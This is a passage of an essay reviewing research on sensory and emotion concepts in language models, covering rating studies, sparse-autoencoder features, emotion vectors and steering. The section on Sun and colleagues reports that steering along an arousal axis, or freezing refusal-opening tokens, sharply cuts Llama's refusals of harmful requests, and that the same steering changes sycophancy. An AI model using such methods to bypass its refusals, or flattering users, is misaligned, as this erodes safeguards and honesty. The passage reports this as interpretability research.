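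Gupta and colleagues also tested their network on nonsense words and asked 281 students which ones suggested a given sense or part of the body. The students' choices correlated with the network's predictions at 0.73 for interoception and 0.69 for hearing, but the correlation for touch was not significant. The interoception correlation may have little to do with the body. Many real words for inner states are abstract nouns, so the network and the students may both have been responding to word endings. One nonsense word with a high predicted rating for interoception was "caeduseousness", which looks like an abstract noun, and students were more likely to choose a word for this sense if it contained the letters "tion".

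### Asking a model for ratings

Large language models can also answer the questionnaire themselves. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Qihui Xu and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) compares models' ratings with the Lancaster norms and with the Glasgow norms, which cover properties such as valence and arousal. The models' ratings matched people's well on features unrelated to the senses or movement, but much less well on sensory and motor ones. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) see such models as a way to separate what language contributes to human concepts from what the senses contribute.

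The study by Qihui Xu and colleagues also compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, whose training included images. GPT-4 was more human-like on dimensions related to vision. Training on images may have helped it learn the visual aspects of word meanings, but GPT-4 was also a more capable model in general, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the images.

A model may have good concepts of objects even if its ratings for the senses are poor. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and took the model's internal representation of the thing described. They used these representations to predict which of three pictured objects people would pick as the odd one out. The predictions were right 52.4% of the time, compared with 43.5% for older word embeddings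 and 33.3% for chance. The test concerned general similarity between objects, to which touch and movement may contribute little.

A model may also have the information but be bad at turning it into a number. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility indirectly by training GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on human ratings. They trained one version on all eleven Lancaster ratings for 2,358 English words, and another on only the six sensory ratings for the Dutch translations of those words. They then asked each version to rate 1,572 other words and used RSA to compare its ratings with people's.

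| Training | Match with people on English words | Match with people on Dutch words (senses only) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 0.125 |
| English ratings | 0.724 | 0.641 |
| Dutch ratings | 0.577 | 0.721 |

Training in either language improved performance in both. The Dutch version's score for rating English words on movement also rose from 0.105 to 0.345, although its training included no movement ratings. The overlap between the human scales may explain part of this. In the Lancaster norms, words with high touch ratings also tend to have high ratings for the hand, so a model that has learned to rate words on touch can already partly rate them on the hand.

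Training on a different task did little to improve the model's ratings. Wu and colleagues trained a third version on 800 multiple-choice questions about perception, and on five of the eleven dimensions its ratings were no better than the original model's. For touch, the correlation between the model's ratings and people's rose from 0.32 to 0.53, compared with 0.83 after training on English ratings.

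Wu and colleagues describe the improvement as a reorganisation of the model's semantic space, but they measured only its ratings, not its activations. The training may instead have taught the model how people use a scale from 0 to 5. Before training, GPT-4o-mini's ratings for vision had a correlation of −0.08 with human ratings, yet vision was the dimension that Chen and colleagues could predict best from simple embeddings, albeit in another language. It seems more plausible that GPT-4o-mini failed to express this information than that it lacked something a much simpler system can learn from text. Difficulty using the scale would also explain why the multiple-choice questions, which involved no scale, helped so little.

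### Free answers and direct ratings

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) mainly study the gap between what 21 models have learned and what they express. They first gave the models a free-association task that psychologists had used with German speakers. The model receives an abstract noun and lists four related properties, situations or associations. The example in the prompt is "sympathy", with the answers "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun".

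Another model then assigned each answer to a category. "Hug" counts as sensorimotor, "friends" as social, "joy" as internal state or emotion, and "sun" as verbal association, so the example has 25% in each. For each category, Chlapanis and colleagues correlated the models' percentages with people's across 293 nouns, and averaged the four correlations. To score well, a model has to mention feelings for the same words as people do, not just as often overall.

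The researchers repeated the test with a second human study, in which participants gave five clues to help someone guess a word. Finally, they asked the models to rate 751 nouns from 1 to 7 on fourteen dimensions, using statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion". The human ceiling is the expected correlation between the averages of two separate groups of people.

| Task | Best model | Correlation with people | Human ceiling |
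|---|---|---|---|
| Four associations, abstract nouns | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.375 | 0.974 |
| Five clues, abstract words | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.361 | 0.909 |
| Five clues, concrete words | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.531 | 0.92 or 0.97 |
| Ratings on fourteen dimensions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.89 or 0.78 |

The paper gives two ceilings for each of the last two tasks. On the ratings task, the best model falls somewhat short of people if the ceiling is 0.89, as in the main text, but nearly matches them if it is 0.78, as in the appendices. Whichever ceiling is used, the models do far better when the prompt names the dimension than when they must produce associations on their own.

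In the first task, the models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer answers about emotion or internal states. Their answers were also more similar to one another's than to people's. Larger models did no better. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, the model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.270 and the one with 27 billion scored 0.196. Claude Opus 4.6, a far stronger model in general, scored 0.264.

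Two features of the design could make the gap look larger than it is. The nouns in the first task were English translations, so the models and the people were not responding to quite the same words. Translation can't be the whole explanation, because the clue-giving study was in English and gave similar results. The automatic coder may also have introduced errors. It agreed with a human expert on 67.2% of answers, while two human coders in the original study agreed on 76.8%. But when Chlapanis and colleagues used human labels for the answers of three models, the average score changed by only 0.014.

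The difference between one model and a group of people is harder to dismiss. Each model did the task ten times, but its answers vary less than those of many people with different lives. If a model gives nearly the same four words for "justice" on every run, its percentages will be coarse, which lowers the correlation. More runs don't solve this. For the smallest Gemma model, the correlation was 0.322 with 100 runs, compared with an average of 0.309 with ten.

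Chlapanis and colleagues say the gap is specific to abstract concepts. Their figures don't quite support this, because the gap is smaller for concrete words but still large. The best model reached only 0.531 on them.

The direct ratings also suggest that the sensory part of the earlier finding by Qihui Xu and colleagues no longer applies to the strongest models, though the weakness on movement remains. Claude Opus 4.6 had an average correlation of 0.868 with people on the sensory dimensions, higher than its 0.779 on internal ones such as emotion and thought. Sensory correlations rose greatly with model size, from −0.086 for the smallest Gemma model to 0.704 for the largest. On self-motion, the only dimension about movement, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.393 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.119, and larger models were not consistently better. The human ratings came from a different study with different questions,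 so the results are not strictly comparable.

The new results also indicate that training on images is neither necessary for good sensory ratings nor enough to guarantee them. Chlapanis and colleagues tested two 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. The text-only model scored 0.807 on the sensory dimensions, while the one that also takes images scored 0.300. The two models differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that training on images makes the ratings worse.

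### Features that follow human ratings

Chlapanis and colleagues next used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to examine activations inside two Gemma 3 models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters. They started with 426 nouns rated high for sensorimotor, internal or social content, or low for concreteness. For each noun, a model wrote ten riddle-like sentences that ended with it. The researchers removed the noun and recorded which SAE features were active just before it would have appeared. A feature became a candidate for a category if it was reliably active for at least five of that category's nouns.

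They then tested the candidates on the 751 nouns from the rating task. They gave Gemma prompts that asked for properties of each noun rather than a rating, and recorded the features at the end of the prompt. For most dimensions, the best feature correlated with human ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8. Correlations were weaker for space, quantity and time. Some features followed human ratings more closely than the model's own ratings did, including on the sensory dimensions, where the smaller Gemma model's ratings were slightly worse than chance.

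The correlations are somewhat inflated because Chlapanis and colleagues chose the best feature for each dimension using the same 751 nouns on which they report its score. They don't describe testing the features on nouns left out of the selection. By a rough calculation, the correlation of an unrelated feature across 751 nouns would typically be within about 0.04 of zero, and the best of 10,000 such features would reach only about 0.15, so luck alone can't explain a correlation of 0.6. Choosing the highest-scoring feature among those that do follow the ratings would probably add a few hundredths to the correlation.

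A more serious problem is that a search through so many features will favour any feature that correlates with the rating, whether or not it represents the property being rated. The study's examples come from the layers that the public website Neuronpedia covers, and those layers often do not contain the best features. The example for the sensory dimensions, with a correlation of 0.575, responds mainly to edible foods. Food words score high on taste and smell, so a food feature will correlate with sensory ratings without representing the senses in general. The example for social content responds to family and kinship, and the one for self-motion to "forceful or momentous events and qualities". These descriptions are uncertain because they come from Claude Opus 4.6 rather than human inspection.

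Choosing features on half the nouns and testing them on the other half would remove the inflation, but a food feature would still pass. Ruling that out would require checking whether the feature still follows sensory ratings among nouns unrelated to food. Concreteness, one of the confounds discussed earlier, would need the same kind of check.

Steering gives some evidence that the features affect what the model writes. In the smaller Gemma model, Chlapanis and colleagues fixed one feature at a time at a high value and repeated the first association task.

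| Feature | Category of answers expected to increase | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory | Sensorimotor | 5.3 |
| Self-motion | Sensorimotor | 4.7 |
| Internal | Internal state and emotion | 9.4 |
| Social | Social | 14.7 |
| Magnitude | Verbal association | 1.7 |

All five changes were in the expected direction, although the last is small and the task has no category for magnitude. Their sizes are hard to compare because the strength of the intervention varied. Chlapanis and colleagues fixed most features at twice the typical activation for the noun that activated each one most. They used half that strength for the internal feature because the model otherwise stopped following the instructions properly.

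Steering doesn't close the gap with people, and we wouldn't expect it to, because it fixes the feature at the same value for every noun. The model then mentions feelings more often whether the noun is "grief" or "theory", but the correlation depends on the differences between nouns. To resemble people more closely, the model would have to mention feelings more for some nouns and less for others.

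### Why a model may leave a dimension out

The pendulum network in the previous section carried information about energy that it didn't use for its predictions. Fixing Gemma's features at a high value, by contrast, does change the model's answers, but under ordinary conditions the features seem to have too little influence to produce human-like associations. Chlapanis and colleagues recorded them at the end of a prompt that asks for properties, so the features correlated with human ratings just before the model wrote its first answer.

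Part of the explanation may be that a rating prompt names the dimension, so the model has only to judge how closely "justice" goes with "human emotion", and its training text contains plenty of evidence about that. In the free task, the model has to choose four answers from its whole vocabulary, and training has made it favour what people tend to write. Text about justice mostly concerns courts, laws and fairness. A volunteer in a psychology study can instead remember being treated unfairly and put down "anger", even if they would rarely mention that feeling when writing about justice.

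Chlapanis and colleagues similarly regard the reliance on verbal associations as a natural result of training a model to predict text, and doubt that larger models or more text will remove it. But their experiments can't separate the effects of that training from those of later training, because the Llama and Gemma models they tested were tuned to follow instructions, and the commercial models are assistants too. Companies train assistants to give informative answers, which may favour "fairness" over "anger" as a property of justice. Running the same task on versions of the models without the later training would show how much of the gap comes from learning to predict text.

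## How emotion concepts are arranged inside models

Grief and delight would both score high on a rating of how strongly a word relates to emotion, so that rating can't separate them. Psychologists usually tell emotions apart with two scales, valence (pleasantness) and arousal (intensity). Grief and delight differ most obviously in valence. Panic and boredom are both unpleasant, but panic is higher in arousal. Several studies from 2026 have found something like these two scales in the activations of language models. Models may have learned how human feelings are organised, but a similar arrangement might also come from the words people use for feelings.

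### The circle of emotions

In 1980, the psychologist James Russell proposed that emotions lie around a circle, called the affective circumplex, with valence and arousal as its axes. With valence running from left to right and arousal from bottom to top, excitement is at the upper right, contentment at the lower right, depression at the lower left and distress at the upper left. Emotions that feel alike are close together, and opposites are across the circle.

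*Data-Driven Decoding of Russell's Circumplex Model of Affect* (Belaref, Sadok and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the tasks behind the proposal. Russell asked 36 undergraduates to sort 28 emotion words, such as "delighted" and "gloomy", into eight categories. The students also arranged the eight category words around a circle, starting from "aroused", so that similar feelings were close together and opposite ones far apart. The most common position for every word was the one Russell's theory predicted, but agreement was far from complete. For example, 16 students put "contented" where he expected it and 13 put it one place earlier. In both tasks, the students judged what words mean rather than reporting how they felt.

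The circle is therefore a map of emotion concepts. Someone's concept of anger includes what provokes anger, how angry people behave and which words they use. This concept is different from an expression of anger, such as a shout, and from the feeling of anger. An actor can shout without feeling angry, and a reader can recognise a character's anger while feeling calm. Sofroniew and colleagues make a similar distinction in their study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They claim to have found representations of emotion concepts that influence what the model expresses, but state that this doesn't imply that it feels anything.

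*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) cites an earlier finding by Tigges and colleagues (2023) that transformers represent sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text is, along a single direction in the residual stream, which affects what the model writes. This direction captures only valence, so it can separate grief from delight but not panic from boredom, which are both negative.

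### How to make an emotion vector

Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 emotion words, including "happy", "calm" and "desperate". Claude wrote twelve one-paragraph stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, 205,200 stories in total. The researchers ran each story through Claude, recorded the residual stream at each layer and averaged it over every position from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then computed a difference of means for each emotion by subtracting the average across all emotions from the average over that emotion's 1,200 stories.

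The subtraction removes what the stories have in common, such as being short fiction. Differences between topics should mostly cancel out too, because each emotion has stories on the same 100 topics.

The resulting vectors still sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and applied principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. They took enough of these directions to account for half the variation in the neutral activations and removed them from every emotion vector, using the same subtraction as in ablation. This could also remove part of an emotion if neutral texts vary in the same way as emotional ones. Sofroniew and colleagues report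 that their qualitative findings hold with or without this step.

The researchers also converted each vector directly into next-token scores to see which words it makes more likely. The "desperate" vector makes "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely, and the "sad" vector does the same for "grief", "tears" and "lonely". The researchers supplied the 171 words but did not specify how they should be arranged, and none of these results depend on valence or arousal ratings.

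### The arrangement in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues also applied PCA to the 171 emotion vectors to find the main differences among the emotions. They used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The first component accounts for 26% of the variation and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounts for 15% and separates serene or reflective states from angry or playful ones.

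For the 45 emotions with human ratings, position along the first component correlated with valence ratings at 0.81, and position along the second correlated with arousal ratings at 0.66. The first component therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in valence ratings, and the second for a little under half of the variation in arousal ratings.

If the vectors pointed in random directions, each component would account for roughly 0.6% of the variation, so 26% is a large share for one component. But the two components together account for only 41%, so a two-dimensional picture of the emotions, circular or not, leaves out more than half of the variation among them inside Claude. Arousal also has no fixed place in the order of components. Depending on the layer, it appears as a mixture of the second and third.

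The researchers next used the k-means algorithm to divide the vectors into ten groups. One contained joy, excitement and elation, another sadness, grief and melancholy, and a third anger, hostility and frustration. These groupings are sensible, but k-means always returns as many groups as the researcher requests, so getting ten groups is not evidence that the model has ten families of emotion. When Hollowell repeated the analysis on another model, about a third of the group assignments changed between runs with different random starting points, though the broad families remained.

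The overall arrangement of emotion concepts in Claude is fairly stable from the early-middle layers to the late ones, so the result doesn't depend on choosing one particular layer.

### The same method in open models

Claude's training as an assistant may have shaped how it represents emotion, so Hollowell applied the same procedure to the base version of Gemma 2 27B, a Google model trained only to predict text. Anthropic hadn't released its stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones to the same design. In a sample of 300 checked by hand, 298 clearly showed the intended emotion.

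The results were close to Claude's. The first component accounted for 26.7% of the variation and correlated with valence at 0.72, and the second accounted for 13.4% and correlated with arousal at 0.67. Assistant training is evidently not necessary for this kind of arrangement. However, Claude wrote the stories, so the study shows how Gemma represents emotions as Claude portrays them in fiction, and these portrayals may be tidier than those in ordinary text.

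Hollowell doesn't count the arousal result as a successful replication, despite the matching correlation. The arousal axis appeared only in the late layers and only when the analysis included all 171 emotions, whereas the valence axis appeared across layers and with smaller sets. That standard seems fair, since an axis that disappears when a researcher drops some words may reflect the choice of words as much as the model.

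In text from other sources, Hollowell also found that the similarity between two emotion vectors strongly predicted whether they were active on the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.907. This is partly arithmetic, because two vectors that point in nearly the same direction will give similar scores for almost any activation. The vectors are clearly not just word detectors, since even when a document in the same texts contained the emotion word, the vector responded most strongly to that word only 6.1% of the time. However, at least 52% of the vectors responded most strongly to a token with no conceptual content of its own. Tigges and colleagues had found that models collect information about sentiment at punctuation and names, which might explain some of these peaks, but Hollowell treats the peaks as a reason for caution about judging a vector by its top examples.

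van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested two smaller assistants, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote its own set of stories, and the researchers ran both models on both sets. They could therefore separate the effect of the model reading the stories from that of the model that wrote them.

| Model reading the stories | Author of the stories | Highest correlation with valence | Highest correlation with arousal |
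|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.43 |

Valence was easy to find in every case. How easily arousal could be found depended mainly on the source of the stories, and it was easier to find in both models with Gemma's. The study suggests that Gemma's stories contain more varied cues to intensity. The small number of stories may also have made arousal harder to find. With only nine per emotion, no emotion could have a story on each of the 100 topics, so differences between topics would not cancel out as they should in the Claude study.

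The models also differed in where valence appeared. In Apertus, its correlation with the first component was close to zero for the first half of the layers and then rose sharply. In Gemma, it reached 0.83 at layer 16 and fell to 0.14 at layer 17. The overall arrangement of Gemma's emotion vectors hardly changed between those layers, and van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that the information about valence is probably still there. PCA orders components by how much variation they account for, so valence will move to a later component if some other difference between the stories becomes larger at layer 17.

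### Axes fitted to ratings in Llama and Qwen

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) searched directly for valence and arousal in the open models Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, instead of checking whether they emerged from PCA alone. They used GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit comments that people had labelled as neutral or with any of 27 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations at the last token of each comment with that label and subtracted the average for neutral comments. They then asked the model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal, and used regression to find the combinations of principal components that best matched those ratings.

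In Llama, the fitted axes correlated with the ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. These correlations are less impressive than they look, because a regression that can combine several components will usually fit 27 points quite well. Sun and colleagues therefore also tested the axes on 44,728 English words that people had rated. The correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. They suggest, plausibly, that arousal depends more on context, which isolated words lack. Even so, the arousal axis predicted ratings poorly outside the data used to fit it.

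Their evidence for a circle is weaker still. They measured circularity by fitting a circle to the 27 emotions and dividing the average distance from its centre by the standard deviation of those distances. This ratio is infinite for a perfect ring, where every point is the same distance from the centre, and about 2.8 for points spread evenly over a disc. Llama scored 4.08, Qwen3-8B 3.13 and Qwen3-14B 2.76, so the emotions in the largest model were no more ring-like than an evenly filled disc. The labels are also poorly suited to the test, because Llama rated only sadness and disappointment as below neutral in arousal, which leaves the calm half of the circle nearly empty.

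The axes influence what the models write. Adding the valence axis to Llama's activations made its answers to neutral prompts more positive, and subtracting it made them more negative. Adding the arousal axis made the answers more intense but changed their pleasantness little. The axes also affected two behaviours with no obvious connection to emotion.

The first was refusal. Without steering, Llama refused 86.5% of harmful requests in one benchmark. A moderate increase in arousal (a strength of 0.30) reduced this to 59.5%, and an equal decrease raised it to 93.5%. Steering along nine random directions had almost no effect. At a strength of 0.45, refusals fell to about 5%, but between 29% and 71% of outputs under arousal steering were abnormal, so the 5% figure is hard to interpret. The Qwen models needed steering about seven times as strong for a comparable change.

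The second behaviour was sycophancy, measured as how often the model's answer matched the user's stated opinion. On political questions, lowering arousal reduced this rate from 78% to 61%, and raising arousal increased it to 84%. More arousal made Llama more compliant on both measures.

Sun and colleagues propose that steering affects refusals by changing how likely certain words are. Llama's refusals usually begin with "I can't", while compliant answers often begin with words such as "Here". The output vectors for the refusal words lie towards the unpleasant, low-arousal part of the plane, so steering in that direction makes them more likely. To test whether these words matter, the researchers froze the scores of 21 of them after the first step of each answer. Without any steering, this cut refusals from 86.5% to 26.0%, while freezing 21 random tokens changed nothing. If this explanation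 is right, steering towards lower arousal may favour one opening over another without putting the model in anything like a calm or gloomy state.

An emotion's position on the two-axis plane was not enough to predict its effect on refusal. Adding the excitement vector at a strength of 0.10 increased refusals from 86.5% to 90.5%. Under the two-axis account, it should have reduced them, because Llama rated excitement as the most arousing of all 27 emotions. The other five emotion vectors tested, including joy, also increased refusals. All six vectors are differences from neutral comments, so they may share something that distinguishes emotional comments in general.

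### A V instead of a circle

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, also used GoEmotions but reached a different conclusion about the shape of emotion representations. They asked Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct to name the emotion in each comment and, for each model, kept only the comments it labelled correctly. This left between about 14% of comments for Mistral and 21% for LLaMA, and probably favoured the clearest examples.

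Researchers trained a linear classifier for every pair of emotions to tell the two apart from the model's activations. They used each classifier's accuracy on new comments as the distance between its two emotions. For example, if sadness is harder to tell apart from disappointment than from joy, it counts as closer to disappointment. They then used multidimensional scaling to turn these distances into a map, without using ratings.

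The resulting maps are V-shaped, with neutral comments at the bottom, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant emotions along the other. Choi and Weber note that psychologists increasingly favour this layout over the circle, because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions both tend to be intense. The maps matched human valence and arousal ratings better than maps with shuffled labels in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, 17 of Mistral's 32 and 34 of LLaMA's 80. We'd expect this in about one layer in 20 by chance.

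A V-shaped arrangement is curved, which would be a problem for methods that treat each concept as a straight direction. Choi and Weber tested for curvature with Isomap, which measures distance by moving between neighbouring emotions instead of cutting straight across. Isomap was clearly better at placing all the emotions along a single line, as though it had straightened the V, but it made little difference with two or more dimensions. They conclude that the structure is modestly nonlinear and that straight directions remain a good approximation.

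The bend could partly come from using accuracy as a distance. Suppose a classifier separates neutral from both joy and anger with 90% accuracy, and joy from anger with 100% accuracy. On a straight line with neutral in the middle, joy and anger would have to be 1.8 apart, but accuracy can't exceed 1, so the three distances form a triangle with neutral at the point of a V. In Gemma, the average accuracy was above 0.9 in every layer, so this ceiling must have affected many pairs. It may also explain why so many dimensions seemed necessary to fit the distances, about 17 for 20 emotions. Choi and Weber report that their main findings hold with cosine distance, which doesn't have the same ceiling, so the V is probably not just a product of the method.

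A steering experiment on LLaMA tested this more directly, but the result was unclear. Steering the model from anger towards joy produced pleasant, mostly fluent sentences, while steering it from joy towards anger produced barely coherent text in which about 40% of the recognisable words were expletives. If the activations follow a V, steering through neutral might have kept the text coherent, but its coherence was rated 2.40 out of 10, compared with 2.47 for steering directly. However, the researchers steered through neutral by adding two vectors, one towards neutral and one away from it. This is the same as adding their sum, so the model may never have passed through a neutral state.

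Sun and colleagues describe a circle, but their study gives some support to the V. When they steered Llama along the valence axis, its answers became more intense in both directions, as they would along the two arms of a V. They also left neutral comments out of their circle, and these sit at the point of the V in Choi and Weber's maps.

### Agreement between the studies

Valence is the consistent result. It appears in every study, with stories and Reddit comments, base models and assistants, and several ways of measuring distance. Arousal is much less reliable, as this comparison shows for the studies that report correlations with human ratings:

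| Study | Model | How the axes were found | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | First two components | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B, base | First two components | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | First two components, best layer for each | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B | Fitted to the model's own ratings | 0.71 | 0.23 |

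The figures aren't strictly comparable. The first two rows cover 45 emotions, while the last covers tens of thousands of words, most of which don't name an emotion, so it's unclear how much of the difference in arousal comes from the models. The two studies with high correlations also used by far the most stories, all written by Claude. Hollowell cites work by Jeong in which changing only the implementation nearly eliminated agreement between studies, which is a good reason to distrust small differences between these numbers.

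### What the circle establishes

Sofroniew and colleagues treat the arrangement as a sanity check, because they expected simple word embeddings to show something similar. Hollowell's study of Gemma largely supports that expectation. The model's static token embeddings, its starting vectors for each token, already showed much of the arrangement, including the families of similar emotions and a correlation with valence of 0.48. Hollowell also cites older work in which valence, but not arousal, was among the leading components of ordinary word embeddings.

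Shared vocabulary alone could produce a rough map of emotions. Stories about grief and stories about loneliness both contain words such as "tears" and "empty", while stories about joy contain "laughed" and "bright". Averaging the word vectors in each set of stories would put grief near loneliness and far from joy, even if the model didn't represent the events in any of them. Such a map is therefore weak evidence that a model understands emotional situations.

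In Gemma, arousal's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.18 in the static embeddings to 0.67 in the later layers, so the model's own processing seems to contribute most of it. Arousal is therefore more informative about what the model computes than the rest of the circle, but it also replicates least well.

Better evidence of understanding comes from texts where the words stay the same and the emotion changes. This evidence doesn't depend on how the 171 vectors are arranged. Sofroniew and colleagues compared statements that someone was or was not feeling an emotion. In early layers, the vector for that emotion was active at the emotion word in both cases. By the late layers, it had dropped to nearly zero in the negated version. In another test, a text described two people with different emotions and later referred back to each of them. At a word such as "her", the vector for that person's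 emotion became active in the later layers. A static embedding couldn't produce this result, because it is the same for "her" in every sentence.

The match with human ratings is also limited evidence, because the human data are about words. Russell's students sorted words, and the later ratings used in these studies are averages for individual words. A language model learns from how people use those same words, so when its arrangement of emotions matches the human one, the natural conclusion is that it has learned what people mean by "gloomy" or "delighted". The match doesn't show whether human feelings really have two main dimensions, or whether the model has anything besides concepts.

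Two dimensions are too few to capture some of the most important distinctions between emotions. Llama rated anger at −0.67 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, and fear at −0.70 and 0.80. These ratings place them almost together on the circle, even though a frightened person tends to retreat and an angry one to attack. Claude's vectors put anger and fear in different families, so the information that separates them must lie largely outside the plane. In *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?*, Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026) similarly found that language-model embeddings trained to form a circle were easier to interpret but worse at distinguishing closely related emotions.

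Russell's later work helps explain the gap. As Sun and colleagues describe it, he came to treat valence and arousal as properties of core affect, a continuous background feeling that becomes an emotion only when a person attributes it to a cause and names it. Someone might take the same unpleasant agitation for fear after a noise in the dark, or for anger after an insult. On this view, the circle was meant to describe only part of an emotion, so a model could match it perfectly and still not represent the emotion's cause.

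Arousal in people is partly physical and includes a faster heartbeat and tense muscles. The stories describe these symptoms instead of naming the emotion, so an arousal axis derived from the stories might track mentions of pounding hearts rather than emotional intensity. Researchers could separate the two using texts in which someone is physically agitated for another reason, such as a runner finishing a sprint, and texts in which someone is furious but sits completely still.

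## What emotion representations do in a model's behaviour

Even an exact match between the emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the human arrangement of emotions would not show that the vectors affect what Claude writes. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore spent much of their study on when each vector becomes active in a conversation and what happens when they strengthen or weaken it.

### Which emotion the vectors follow

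In the Tylenol experiment described earlier, early layers showed no systematic difference at the digit that changed, so the model seems to have combined the number with the drug only in later layers. The "terrified" vector rose most at the last token before the reply. It seems to track the danger in the situation, or the alarm that would suit the reply. It can't be tracking the user's mood, because the user is happy.

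The negation and pronoun tests in the previous section show the same progression from words to meaning. In another pair of messages, a user says that things with their partner have been really "hard" or really "good" lately, then describes the same anniversary party in the same words. In early layers, the two versions differed mainly at "hard" and "good". In late layers, the "happy" vector stayed higher in the "good" version throughout the party sentence, and the gap was especially clear just before the reply.

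Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages to which a sensible reply would have a different emotional tone, such as one from a user who has just put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. In every case, the "loving" vector was more active at the last token before Claude's reply than at the end of the user's message. Vector activity at that last token also predicted average activity over the first 20 tokens of the reply, with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for activity at the end of the user's message. This suggests that Claude's tone is largely set before its first word, although eight messages is a small sample.

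Claude also represents the speaker's emotion separately from the other party's. The researchers generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, assigned each speaker a random emotion, and computed new vectors for both emotions during each speaker's turns. The vector for the current speaker's anger was nearly the same whether the human or the assistant was speaking. The vector for the other party's anger was also similar in both cases, but nearly at right angles to the first. Replacing the two roles with "Person 1" and "Person 2" made little difference. The researchers found no direction reserved for the assistant's own emotions.

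The vectors for the current speaker's emotions and those for the other speaker's emotions also had different effects. When the researchers greeted Claude and added the current speaker's "afraid" vector, Claude wrote that it didn't know what to do and needed help. It offered reassurance when they added the other speaker's "afraid" vector, and apologised when they added the other speaker's "angry" vector. The other-speaker vectors therefore seem to include a suitable reaction as well as the other person's emotion.

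The original vectors follow whichever emotion matters at each point in the text, which Sofroniew and colleagues call the "locally operative" emotion. If Claude breaks off a cheerful conversation to write about a grieving widow, the vectors should follow her grief during the story and may return to the assistant's tone afterwards. A person's mood lasts longer, so someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

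The researchers who failed to find a lasting record of a character's mood also looked for representations of hidden emotions. They computed vectors from dialogues in which a character feels one emotion and displays another. These vectors responded mostly to denial, so they represented covering up an emotion rather than the emotion itself. When the researchers added the vector for hidden fear, a character whose life was under threat answered, "I'm not afraid. I'm a man."

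### Preferences between activities

To test whether the vectors affect choices, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities in eight categories, ranging from helpful and social to aversive and unsafe. They offered Claude every pair in both orders, for 4,032 comparisons, and recorded which option the model scored higher as its next token. They then calculated an Elo score for each activity, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often the model prefers one activity to the other. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

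The researchers then asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured the activation of the emotion vectors at the words describing the activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. But Claude's favourite activity, openly admitting uncertainty or error, scored 2885 and barely activated "blissful". Work that Claude finds boring activated "blissful" as strongly as being thanked did, yet scored only 1159. All eight unsafe activities scored 740 or less, with positive activation for "hostile" and negative for "blissful", so part of both correlations probably comes from the contrast between harmful requests and everything else.

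In the steering experiment, the researchers split the activities into two groups of 32 and added an emotion vector only at the words for activities in one group. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would now win about 77% with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" one. Across 35 vectors, those whose activation had correlated more strongly with preference changed the scores more when added (r = 0.85).

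The steering strength was 0.5 times the typical size of an activation, which was enough to make Claude lose track of the activity in the fraud example described earlier. Claude may therefore have chosen some activities partly because it no longer recognised them. The correlation of 0.85 doesn't rule this out, since Claude would also favour an activity that it registered only as something vaguely pleasant. But weaker steering in the fraud example changed Claude's attitude to an activity that it still understood.

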